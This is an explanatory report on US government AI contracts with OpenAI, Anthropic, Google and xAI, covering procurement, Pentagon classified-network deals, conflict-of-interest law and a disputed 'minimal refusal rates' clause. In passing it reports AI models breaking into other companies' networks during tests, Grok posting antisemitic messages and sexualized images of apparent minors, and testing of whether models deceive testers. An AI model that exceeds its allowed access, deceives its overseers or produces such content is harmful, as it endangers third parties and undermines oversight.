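# Government contracts with AI developers: conflicts of interest, safety claims and the question of withdrawal

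## What AI companies sell to governments and what they promise about safety

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which most people know through the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. People in the field call these companies labs, though they are now large businesses. xAI has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. The labs sell to consumers, other firms and governments, above all the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.

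Some of these labs have also warned the public that advanced models could help an amateur build a biological weapon or could escape human control, and they have published rules for themselves to guard against these risks. Critics, officials and the labs disagree about whether government sales interfere with those rules.

Much, but not all, of the Pentagon's use of the models is clerical, such as filling in travel forms, drafting policy and planning logistics. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, software that pools the military's data sources and that the Army has used to help choose targets. The paper also mentions a drone-swarm contest in January 2026 in which one successful entrant planned to use an OpenAI model to turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for machines.

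### How governments buy AI

US agencies normally buy things under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which checks federal spending for Congress, reviewed 44 contracts and agreements behind 13 AI purchases. Agencies can sign a fixed-price contract when they know what they want, or agree to cover the seller's costs when they don't. In some cases, the agency had set no requirement for AI, and the industry brought it the product.

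The labs' best-known Pentagon deals are Other Transaction agreements, which are flexible contracts, often for prototypes, that are exempt from most of the standard rules. The journalist Jack Poulson points out that these agreements do not have to be disclosed on USASpending.gov, the government's spending website, because they fall outside the regulation.

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop "agentic AI workflows" for a range of missions (CDAO, 2025). In an agentic workflow, a model carries out a chain of steps with little supervision. Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet* adds that the awards were two-year Other Transaction agreements, and that the prototypes were to read classified data, reason across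 it and make recommendations within the military's existing software.

A contract's ceiling is the most it may pay, so a lab with a "$200 million contract" could earn up to $200 million from it but may earn far less. Toh and Ayoub give an example from outside the labs. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. The work never produced an effective prototype, and the Army has since transferred the contract to Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons.

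Civilian agencies mostly buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates prices for the whole government. It runs a catalogue of approved vendors, and since 2025 it has also struck government-wide discount deals under the name OneGov. *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* (Edwards, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their tools for $1 in August 2025. xAI then undercut them with a deal that gave each agency access to Grok for 42 cents over 18 months, until March 2027, with xAI engineers to help set it up. GSA announced it as the longest OneGov AI agreement up to that point.

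No company makes money at a price of 42 cents, so any return has to come later. The xAI agreement allows for this by letting agencies upgrade to enterprise subscriptions, which have higher usage limits and meet stricter government security standards.

Labs also sell to governments through other companies. Palantir, a data-analytics firm with large military contracts, and Amazon, whose cloud division hosts government data, have offered Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies since late 2024. OpenAI's models reached government in a similar way through Microsoft. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* notes that the Pentagon had cleared Microsoft's OpenAI-based cloud services for the highest level of classified work before it awarded a contract to OpenAI itself. In these arrangements the agency may have no direct contract with the lab,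 so any conditions the lab sets have to go through the intermediary.

Outside the United States, a partnership often starts with a memorandum of understanding. The British government signed one with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. A memorandum names areas for cooperation, such as public services or security research. It is not legally binding and is not a purchase, though sales may follow.

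### Who supplies the Pentagon

The Pentagon sorts its computer systems by how sensitive their data are, and a company needs separate clearance for each level. The Pentagon's main platform for everyday work is GenAI.mil, which it launched in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. The platform handles sensitive but unclassified material. Gemini was the first model on it. At the start of July, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put the number of users at almost 1.7 million. ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform on August 31, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

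Classified networks are a separate market. Until early 2026, Claude was the only one of the four labs' models in use there, through Palantir, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). In February 2026, xAI and then OpenAI reached agreements with the Pentagon for classified work. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited both agreements in a July letter to the defense secretary. On May 1, the War Department's press release *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight suppliers: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of them build models, while others mainly provide chips or cloud computing. Reflection had not yet released a model to the public when Warren wrote her letter. In May it was unclear whether all eight already had clearance to operate on those networks.

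Anthropic is missing from the list because it refused to drop its contractual limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, which bars the supplier from covered government work. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*), a month after another court struck down a parallel one. By then the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, its technology chief told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

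The position of the four labs as of September 2026 was this:

| Lab | July 2025 award | GenAI.mil (unclassified) | May 2026 classified-network agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Since December 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Since August 2026 | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Since August 2026 | Yes, as part of SpaceX |
| Anthropic | Yes | Planned, then dropped | No |

### How fast the market has grown

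For *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched federal contracts for descriptions containing "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The potential value of these contracts rose from $4.6 billion for those that took effect between January 2022 and September 2023 to $91.8 billion, about twenty times as much, for those that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026.

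The later period is about thirty months long and the earlier one about twenty, so the increase in the monthly average is closer to thirteenfold. Potential value is also a ceiling, and agencies had actually committed $7.2 billion, or about 8% of it. The search covers every seller of anything that an agency described as AI, and large, established vendors now dominate. The four July 2025 awards have a combined ceiling of $800 million, which would be less than 1% of the total. The figure indicates that the government is buying far more AI than before, almost all of it for defense, but it doesn't measure how much the labs earn from these purchases.

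A complete figure for military AI spending may not exist. Toh and Ayoub explain that so many military systems now include AI that its cost is hard to separate out, and that the Pentagon's intelligence units can keep their spending secret.

### What the labs promise

A safety claim is a lab's public statement about how safe its product is, what the product will not be used for, or what the lab will do if the product proves unsafe. Labs make these claims in usage policies, safety frameworks and published test results.

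A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. Typical entries are weapons development, fraud and covert surveillance. Customers accept the policy as part of their terms of service, and the lab can cut off those who break it. Governments often negotiate different terms. A lab can write exceptions into an agency's contract, as Anthropic began to do in 2024 for some intelligence work, or it can accept an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use the model for any legal purpose, even one the policy forbids. The Pentagon described its May 2026 agreements as covering "lawful operational use", and Warren complained that it had disclosed nothing else about their terms. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of related contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, that The Intercept has since obtained.

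In a safety framework, an AI lab names dangerous abilities in advance and promises to test each new model for them and to have particular protections in place before it releases a model that has one. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model Claude Opus 4 would give real help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a chemical or biological weapon. It therefore released the model with filters to block such help and tighter security against theft.

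These frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes. A model can fall below every threshold in them and still be a bad tool for choosing targets or judging benefit claims. The frameworks are also mostly voluntary, and each lab can change its own.

Labs make factual claims about safety when they publish test results. A lab usually releases a major new model with a long document, called a system card or model card, that reports such things as how often the model goes along with dangerous requests, how often it makes things up, and whether it tried to deceive its testers. The lab does most of the testing itself. Outside bodies do some of it, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the US Commerce Department that tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with labs. The results apply only to the version tested, which matters a good deal for government work because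 the Pentagon runs versions that the labs have tuned for government.

### Conflicts of interest and deficient products

A conflict of interest is a situation in which someone's own interest could bias a judgment that others rely on, whether or not it does. Suppose a family buying a house hires an inspector recommended by the seller's agent. The inspector has a conflict of interest because the agent might not recommend an inspector again after a harsh report. The report may be honest, but the family would still be sensible to want a second opinion.

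A lab has a conflict of interest when it judges whether its own model is safe enough for a government's purpose. Officials and the public rely on that judgment, but the lab could gain or lose a customer by it. Any company that vouches for its own goods has a similar conflict, but unlike most customers, a government also writes the rules for the industry.

US procurement law has a narrower concept, the organizational conflict of interest. It covers a contractor whose other work could bias its advice to the government, let it shape the rules of a purchase in its own favor, or give it unfair access to information. The standard case is a company that drafts the requirements for a new system and then bids to build it. A lab can easily have a conflict of interest in the everyday sense without having one under procurement law.

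A deficient product here means an AI model that tests or incidents show to fall short, for a given use, of the contract, the government's rules or the lab's own claims. The definition specifies the use because a product can work well for one job and be dangerous for another. An aluminum ladder that holds its advertised weight is good for painting a house but deadly for working near power lines, since aluminum conducts electricity. The most frequent example below is Grok, which had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X only days before xAI's Pentagon award.

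Fina and Suzor's *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* says that an AI contractor might misdescribe what it sells by inflating the model's accuracy, concealing its biases, or overstating how well it protects data. It also explains why deficiency will be hard to prove in court. Agencies know that these models make mistakes and buy them anyway, so an error doesn't by itself show that the government got less than it paid for. And when an official makes the final decision with a model's help, the seller can argue that the official's judgment caused the harm.

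Government contracts with AI labs raise two separate questions. The first is whether the contracts bias what labs say and do about safety. A lab with Pentagon business might loosen its usage policy, raise a threshold in its safety framework, or withhold a bad test result that it would otherwise have published. The second is whether a lab would withdraw, and whether it should, if its product fell short. Withdrawing here means ceasing to supply the government, either altogether or for particular uses. The answer to one question doesn't settle the other. A lab might report every flaw in its model and still keep supplying it, because it fears reprisals or expects a worse model to replace it. A lab might also withdraw after a bad enough failure, even if its public statements had drifted toward what its customer wanted to hear.

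## The view that government contracts compromise safety claims

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies and often criticizes the power of AI companies. In September 2026 she told The Intercept that trusting labs to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She also said that letting labs judge risks "with life-or-death consequences" is a "subversion of democratic processes".

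Soon after the Pentagon's four awards of July 2025, Khlaaf said in comments on the AI Now Institute's site that an independent check of the maker's claims has always been a "core requirement" for military and safety-critical systems. Such checks usually take much longer than the Pentagon had allowed, and the Pentagon had just halved the office that oversees operational testing of new military systems. Khlaaf accepted that some research and experimental contracts can do without these checks, but the Pentagon had announced these awards as a way to address "critical national security challenges". Based on published test results, she thought the four labs' models would probably fall short of the usual defense standards.

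Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has led a coalition in sending three letters to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money and use AI. The first, Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI's Grok*, argued in August 2025 that Grok's "ideological bias, erratic behavior, and tolerance for hate speech" made it incompatible with the administration's own AI principles. A second letter followed in October. The coalition sent the third, Public Citizen's *Third Letter Sent to OMB Urging the Suspension and Removal of Grok*, in February 2026, after Grok had produced sexualized images of women and apparent minors. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues on legal grounds that the failures were foreseeable, that more than thirty organizations had warned of them, and that the administration's own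 policy should rule out further use.

These letters are mainly about whether Grok is fit for government use. They are relevant to conflicts of interest because a lab's safety claims matter most when the customer isn't checking them.

### How a sale could bend a safety claim

The simplest worry is that a seller will overstate how reliable its model is. Khlaaf has a less obvious worry about which risks a lab chooses to discuss. She told The Intercept that the labs' forecasts so far have been light on evidence and "emphasize self-beneficial skewed risks", such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. Such warnings make the product sound powerful, and an arms race is a reason to buy more of it. A warning that the current model often misreads satellite photographs would be much worse for business. However, OpenAI and Anthropic talked about existential risk years before they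 had Pentagon contracts, so the contracts can't be the only reason they do it.

A lab may also report faults late. It usually tests a model before anyone else does, so it often learns of a flaw before its customer. Procurement law gives it a reason to wait until it can announce the flaw together with a fix. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the government's rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), officials must presume that a company with recent deficient performance is unfit for a new contract, unless the cause was beyond its control or it has taken corrective action. The same rules let the government suspend a contractor whose managers knowingly fail to disclose credible evidence of fraud, bribery, a violation of the False Claims Act or a significant overpayment, but that list doesn't include ordinary flaws in a model.

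In classified work, the lab may not learn of a failure. A US airstrike killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. Biddle recounts that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part, he said he didn't know.

The government kept using Grok through a series of public failures, which complicates this part of the case. A seller has less reason to hide faults if its customer will stay after they come out.

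Refusals are a third point of pressure. Consumer chatbots decline many requests on safety grounds, including some that are part of a soldier's job, such as ranking targets for a drone strike, which ordinary ChatGPT won't do. A military customer will see some of these refusals as defects and ask the lab to remove them. The lab can have good reasons to agree, so it is hard for an outsider to tell whether it made a sensible adjustment or gave up a safeguard to win the contract.

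Finally, a lab may keep quiet about an agency that buys from it, particularly when that agency also sets the rules. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), argues that the rules for military AI increasingly come from contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies rather than from laws or regulations. She calls this "regulation by contract". A lab that dislikes a rule must take it up with its customer, usually in private. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic has shown other labs what can happen when a company disagrees openly. Warren also cited a press report that officials hoped the May 2026 deals with other suppliers would push Anthropic to drop its objections to an "any lawful use" term.

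### What the labs agreed to do for the Pentagon

Outsiders knew little about the contracts until September 2026, when The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of documents. It had sued under the Freedom of Information Act with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The documents cover the July 2025 agreements with all four labs and some later amendments.

The labs had agreed to do much more than sell software. According to Biddle, each agreement has an "information sharing" provision. The Pentagon may give the labs briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, its plans for adopting AI, and the datasets it uses to measure how well models do military tasks. In return, the labs brief the Pentagon on how their models perform, what people might use them for and where the technology is heading.

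The labs also advise on policy. They agreed to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI", in the words of Google's agreement, and to comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting it. The stated purpose of those comments is to ensure that AI "can be delivered and scaled to meet the warfighter's needs". In the passages that The Intercept quotes, the labs are asked how the Pentagon should adopt their kind of product, but not whether it should do so for a given job. Because they sell the product, they would be an odd choice to advise on that question.

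Other duties resemble consulting. Google was to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on using it responsibly. Engineers and policy staff from all four labs were to join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. The Pentagon hoped this exchange would help refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

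Khlaaf objects most to the "risk forecasting" exercises, in which the labs predict the dangers their own coming models might pose. The reason stated in the contracts is that labs know what is coming next and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". This is a fair point, since outsiders can't say much about a model that only its developer has seen. But the lab also hopes to sell that model to the Pentagon. A forecast of serious danger could delay the sale, and the Pentagon would have little to compare the forecast with.

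Later versions of the contracts added further deliverables, which the government blacked out on grounds of military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. A February 27, 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world. Its "System Oversight" section is entirely redacted. The Google and xAI papers have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, so the absence means little for now.

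Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the labs are "far more closely integrated" into the Pentagon's AI work than people had understood. She thinks this casts doubt on the limits the labs say they have placed on that work. OpenAI replied that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The other three labs did not comment.

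The papers are good evidence that the labs hold conflicting roles, but much weaker evidence of how the labs have behaved in those roles, because a contract lists what a company must deliver and doesn't record what its staff said in the briefings.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

One document in the release, an updated version of OpenAI's contract labeled P00003, seemed to come closer to proof. Its deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, 2026, indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

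The dispute is over whether the P00003 that The Intercept received is the one that OpenAI signed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that its reporters had requested only final, executed contracts, and that none of the papers they received were marked as drafts. When they asked the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon, the lawyer confirmed that this was the final version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed time to look into it.

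A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested the document might be a draft. He promised a full explanation but then stopped answering. Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and the correct one would follow, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the clause. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed the language in an earlier draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it.

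The Intercept, which discloses that it is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles as training data, did not get the final text from either party. The contract update of February 27 has the same heading about Mission Models, but all the text under it is blacked out. OpenAI's account fits the known facts. Government offices sometimes release the wrong draft, and the lawyer may have confirmed the document without comparing versions. The account would also explain why the Pentagon reversed itself only after OpenAI heard about the document.

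Even on that account, the Pentagon asked a lab for a model that would seldom refuse, which is direct evidence of the pressure. If OpenAI is right, the lab resisted it.

What the phrase would have meant in practice is also unclear. Khlaaf reads it as "likely referring to little or no safeguards". A milder reading is possible. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents can't help people who defend against them, and removing only mistaken refusals like this one could produce a low refusal rate. The document doesn't specify which requests the Pentagon had in mind.

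The redactions also affect one of OpenAI's public safety claims. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI wrote that its deal had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's. The Intercept reads the deal as ultimately permitting any use that the government considers legal. Outsiders would need both companies' full agreements to settle the matter, and neither is public.

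### Organizational conflicts of interest

US procurement law has dealt with conflicting roles like these for decades. The rules on organizational conflicts of interest, in subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), aim to prevent "conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment" and unfair competitive advantage. Lawyers usually sort the conflicts into three types, called biased ground rules, impaired objectivity and unequal access to information. Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule* traces these names to a 1995 decision by the Government Accountability Office and notes that subpart 9.5 only implies the three types.

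In January 2025, the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, proposed moving the conflict-of-interest rules from subpart 9.5 to a new subpart 3.12 (Federal Register, 2025). Later that year the council rewrote Part 3 without adopting the proposal, which it left for a separate rulemaking, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45*. The rules therefore remain at subpart 9.5. Almost all agencies already apply the rewritten FAR through temporary deviations from the old text. The council proposed a permanent version of Part 9 on September 18, 2026, with comments due a month later and no date for a final rule, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

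The standard case of **biased ground rules** is a company that drafts the requirements and then bids. Section 9.505-2 of *FAR Overhaul* normally bars a contractor from supplying a system if it helped prepare the work statement for the competitive purchase, or if its material led "directly, predictably, and without delay" to one.

The labs' advice on strategy raises this concern, but the rule would probably not cover it, because general advice on strategy is quite different from a work statement. There are also exceptions for a company that helped develop the system and for cases in which several contractors helped with the work statement, and the four labs could plausibly claim both. The regulation treats a developer's head start as unavoidable. In one of its examples, a company that defines the performance an agency needs from a rocket fuel, but has not developed the fuel, may not take the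 follow-on contract. In another, which seems much closer to the labs' position, a company that develops new electronic equipment and writes the specifications may go on to sell the equipment.

A contractor has **impaired objectivity** when its judgment on one job affects its interests elsewhere. Khlaaf's complaint about risk forecasts is an example. Section 9.505-3 forbids hiring a contractor to evaluate its own offers, or a competitor's, without safeguards to keep it objective. A lab that predicts the dangers of its next model is judging its own product, but it isn't evaluating an offer, so the rule doesn't quite fit. An official could still act on the general principle against conflicting roles, because the regulation covers situations beyond those it lists.

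There is a precedent from another industry. *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse* (Prince, Ramish and colleagues, 2025) discusses the 2022 statute behind the proposed move to subpart 3.12. Congress passed that statute after an outcry over a consultancy that had advised drug companies and their regulator at the same time. A lab that advises the Pentagon on AI risk has a more direct stake than that consultancy had, because it is advising on its own product.

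One possible conflict is unequal access to information, where a contractor learns something on one job that helps it win another. The labs can receive the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI and some of its test datasets. The plans would help a company decide what to build. The datasets could help even more, because a lab that has seen the test can train its model to do well on it. All four labs have the same provision, so none gains much over the other three, but a newcomer would be at a disadvantage. However, the regulation defines an unfair advantage narrowly. It mainly covers source selection information, meaning the material an agency uses to choose a winner, and proprietary information obtained without proper authorization, whereas the Pentagon gives the labs its plans openly, under contract.

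All of this assumes that subpart 9.5 applies, and it probably doesn't apply to the July 2025 awards. Those awards were Other Transaction agreements, which the subpart never mentions; it covers "contracts". The Pentagon could have written similar protections into the agreements, but the redactions make it hard to know whether it did. The rules would matter again if a prototype led to an ordinary contract, because officials must consider whether earlier work creates a conflict on the new contract. They also apply when a civilian agency buys a model under an ordinary contract.

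Even then, the rules leave officials a lot of discretion. An agency must award the contract to the winning bidder unless it finds a conflict that it can't avoid or mitigate. If it finds one, the agency head or a senior delegate can waive the rule in writing by deciding that applying it would not serve the government's interest.

### Officials and executives with two roles

Some of the conflicts of interest are personal. Elon Musk worked for the Trump administration in early 2025 as a special government employee, a temporary status that let him keep his companies. He led the cost-cutting effort known as DOGE and left at the end of May. About six weeks later, the Pentagon announced its award to his company xAI.

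In September 2025 Senator Warren asked the Pentagon whether officials had ever discussed xAI's contract with Musk while he was in government, and whether DOGE had reviewed it. Her office's account, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), cites a former Pentagon contracting official who said the xAI award "came out of nowhere" after the Pentagon had been considering other companies for months. Warren also pointed out that Musk had had access to sensitive data on contracts, national security and personnel, and said she saw no sign of limits on how xAI could use what it learned.

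Members of the U.S. House of Representatives had raised a related case in *Congressional letter to administration on DOGE use of AI*. A DOGE staffer who also worked for SpaceX had reportedly built an AI assistant for colleagues on xAI's Grok-2 model and hosted it on a personal website. The members warned that Musk could profit from government data and contracting opportunities that his competitors could not get.

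These facts justify the questions, but they don't show that Musk influenced the award. Three other labs received the same ceiling on the same day, so xAI's terms were not unusual, but how xAI came to be one of the four remains unexplained. In July 2026 Warren asked a similar question about Reflection, which won a place on the classified networks before it had released a model. She asked whether any Pentagon official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, or his representatives. Her letter contains no evidence that such a conversation took place.

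In June 2025 the Army brought in executives more openly by creating Detachment 201, a unit of technology leaders who serve part-time in the Army Reserve as senior advisers with the rank of lieutenant colonel. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) names the first four: the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, OpenAI's chief product officer Kevin Weil, and Bob McGrew, an adviser at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab who had earlier led research at OpenAI. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Army would try to prevent conflicts between these officers' duties and the civilian jobs they still held. The Army says they make no purchasing decisions.

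That deals with the crudest conflict, in which an officer picks their own employer's product. An adviser can still influence what the Army decides it needs. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credits the first group with advising on the Army's most important challenges and influencing several initiatives. The new cohort brought the total to seven, and The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* notes growing concern about companies that hold billions of dollars in defense contracts.

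For the four labs, though, this is a small part of the case. Only one of the first four officers, Weil, held a post at any of them, and by June 2026 the Army was describing him as OpenAI's former product chief.

### Does a conflict of interest show bias?

The main reply to Khlaaf and Public Citizen is that a person or company can have a conflict of interest and still behave well. Two labs can cite evidence of this from their own conduct. Anthropic lost its place on the Pentagon's classified networks because it would not give up its contractual limits, and OpenAI says it removed the clause on refusals.

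Labs have also published information that a seller would prefer to keep quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic recently disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' computer networks during tests. Khlaaf cites these disclosures as a reason to doubt that labs should help design safeguards at all. But the labs reported the break-ins themselves, even though one was supplying the Pentagon and the other had been fighting to remain a supplier. This suggests that government business does not reliably make labs hide embarrassing faults.

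Critics can answer that the law on conflicts doesn't require proof of bias. Officials must identify a potential conflict as early as they can and deal with it before they award the contract, because a slanted judgment is hard to recognize afterward. A lab that softened a risk forecast for the Pentagon would leave few public traces, especially in papers the government redacts. The lack of proven cases is therefore weak evidence that the labs have been candid, though it isn't evidence that they have lied.

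The case justifies giving less weight to a lab's assurances about a product it is selling to the government, but not treating those assurances as false. To show that the contracts have changed what labs say, critics would need to find changes in safety policies, or in what labs report, that came after the contracts and have no better explanation.

Khlaaf also makes an objection that would apply even to an honest lab. She told The Intercept that private companies are making decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations", including the choice of guardrails. By that standard, Anthropic's refusal to give up its limits doesn't solve the problem, because a company was still deciding what the military could do.

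## The view that safety-minded companies should take the work

Anthropic and OpenAI agree with Khlaaf that decisions in war belong to the state. Unlike Khlaaf, they conclude from this that elected governments should have the best AI available, and that companies worried about its dangers should be among the suppliers.

### The labs' reasons for government work

The first argument is about defense. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that using AI to defend the United States and other democracies is of existential importance. A company that only wanted military sales could say the same, but Amodei also says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That decision is harder to explain as a sales tactic, though it presumably didn't hurt the company's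 standing with the US government.

OpenAI also argues, in the principles for national security work it published in July 2026, that "democratic accountability requires democratic capacity." It says officials who have no access to powerful AI, or don't understand it, can neither govern its use nor defend against it.

Some of the work is easy to justify on these grounds. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists cyber defense partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and several European countries. Hospitals and power grids need protection from hackers regardless of one's view of the Pentagon. The paper also mentions giving selected US and allied agencies access to the GPT-Rosalind model for public health and defense against biological attack.

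The argument from democracy covers only governments that answer to voters and courts. OpenAI concedes that some important American allies may not fit a framework based on democracy. It says strategic alignment may matter in those cases but shouldn't decide the question by itself. This position could allow sales that the argument doesn't support.

The labs also argue that a supplier can influence how a government uses AI. It can negotiate limits, warn officials about uses for which the technology isn't ready, and point out gaps in the rules. OpenAI says it will do all of these. Its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) also promises $5 million in training, technical support and credits to the public bodies that oversee governments. The credits are for OpenAI's own products, so they could also win the company customers among those bodies.

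Google's public case has been more general. In February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", as Fortune (2025) reported.

### Where the labs differ over control

Anthropic wanted its contract to forbid two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person. It accepted every other lawful use. Amodei thinks mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, even where the law still allows it. He objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thinks today's models aren't reliable enough, and he accepts that such weapons may one day be critical to national defense. He says that Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable, but that the Pentagon did not accept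 the offer.

A week later, Amodei (2026) added in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the bans concerned broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no part in operational decisions. This distinction makes sense when the parties sign the contract, but it is harder to maintain when someone later has to decide whether a particular program counts as mass surveillance.

OpenAI announced the same two limits and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But it accepted a contract that allows use for all lawful purposes, and it relies heavily on controlling how its models run.

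Google kept less control than OpenAI. Its April 2026 agreement for classified networks includes language against domestic mass surveillance, and against autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that Google "can't veto usage".

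Google has a weaker contract than OpenAI, but it can still turn down individual projects, and it was more cautious than OpenAI on one of them. In February it left the Pentagon's $100 million drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI stayed in through a partner's entry.

### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

OpenAI's agreement is the best test of the view, because the company has published some of the wording and explained why it thinks its safeguards will work. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) quotes a memo that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent to staff before the agreement. He proposed a contract covering every use except those that were unlawful or "unsuited to cloud deployments, such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons".

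OpenAI reached the agreement on February 27, 2026, hours after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic had collapsed, and published parts of it the next day. The main clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Further clauses deal with the company's limits:

- **Weapons:** The system may not control autonomous weapons by itself if "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".
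- **Other high-stakes decisions:** The system will not take over decisions for which the same authorities require human approval.
- **Surveillance:** Intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment and other named laws and orders. The contract also rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities".

Many of OpenAI's users and employees were unhappy with this. Altman conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On March 2, the company announced amendments. The new text prohibits "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and states that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through personal data bought commercially. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that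 its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

OpenAI relies on more than the contract's wording. It runs the models only in cloud data centers and doesn't supply copies for "edge" devices, such as the computer on board a drone. Every request therefore has to pass through what OpenAI calls its safety stack, which includes classifiers (programs that check for forbidden uses) and the model's own training to refuse some requests. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers and has "full discretion" over the whole stack. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI says it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

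OpenAI cited these arrangements when it claimed that its contract offered better protection than Anthropic's earlier one. It said other labs had reduced or removed their models' safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. A model can still do what a usage policy forbids, whereas OpenAI's system is supposed to refuse such requests or at least let the company find out about them.

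Part of this argument has outside support. The procurement scholar Tillipman (2026) writes in the abstract of a longer paper that OpenAI's control over its infrastructure may constrain the Pentagon more than Anthropic's proposed bans would have.

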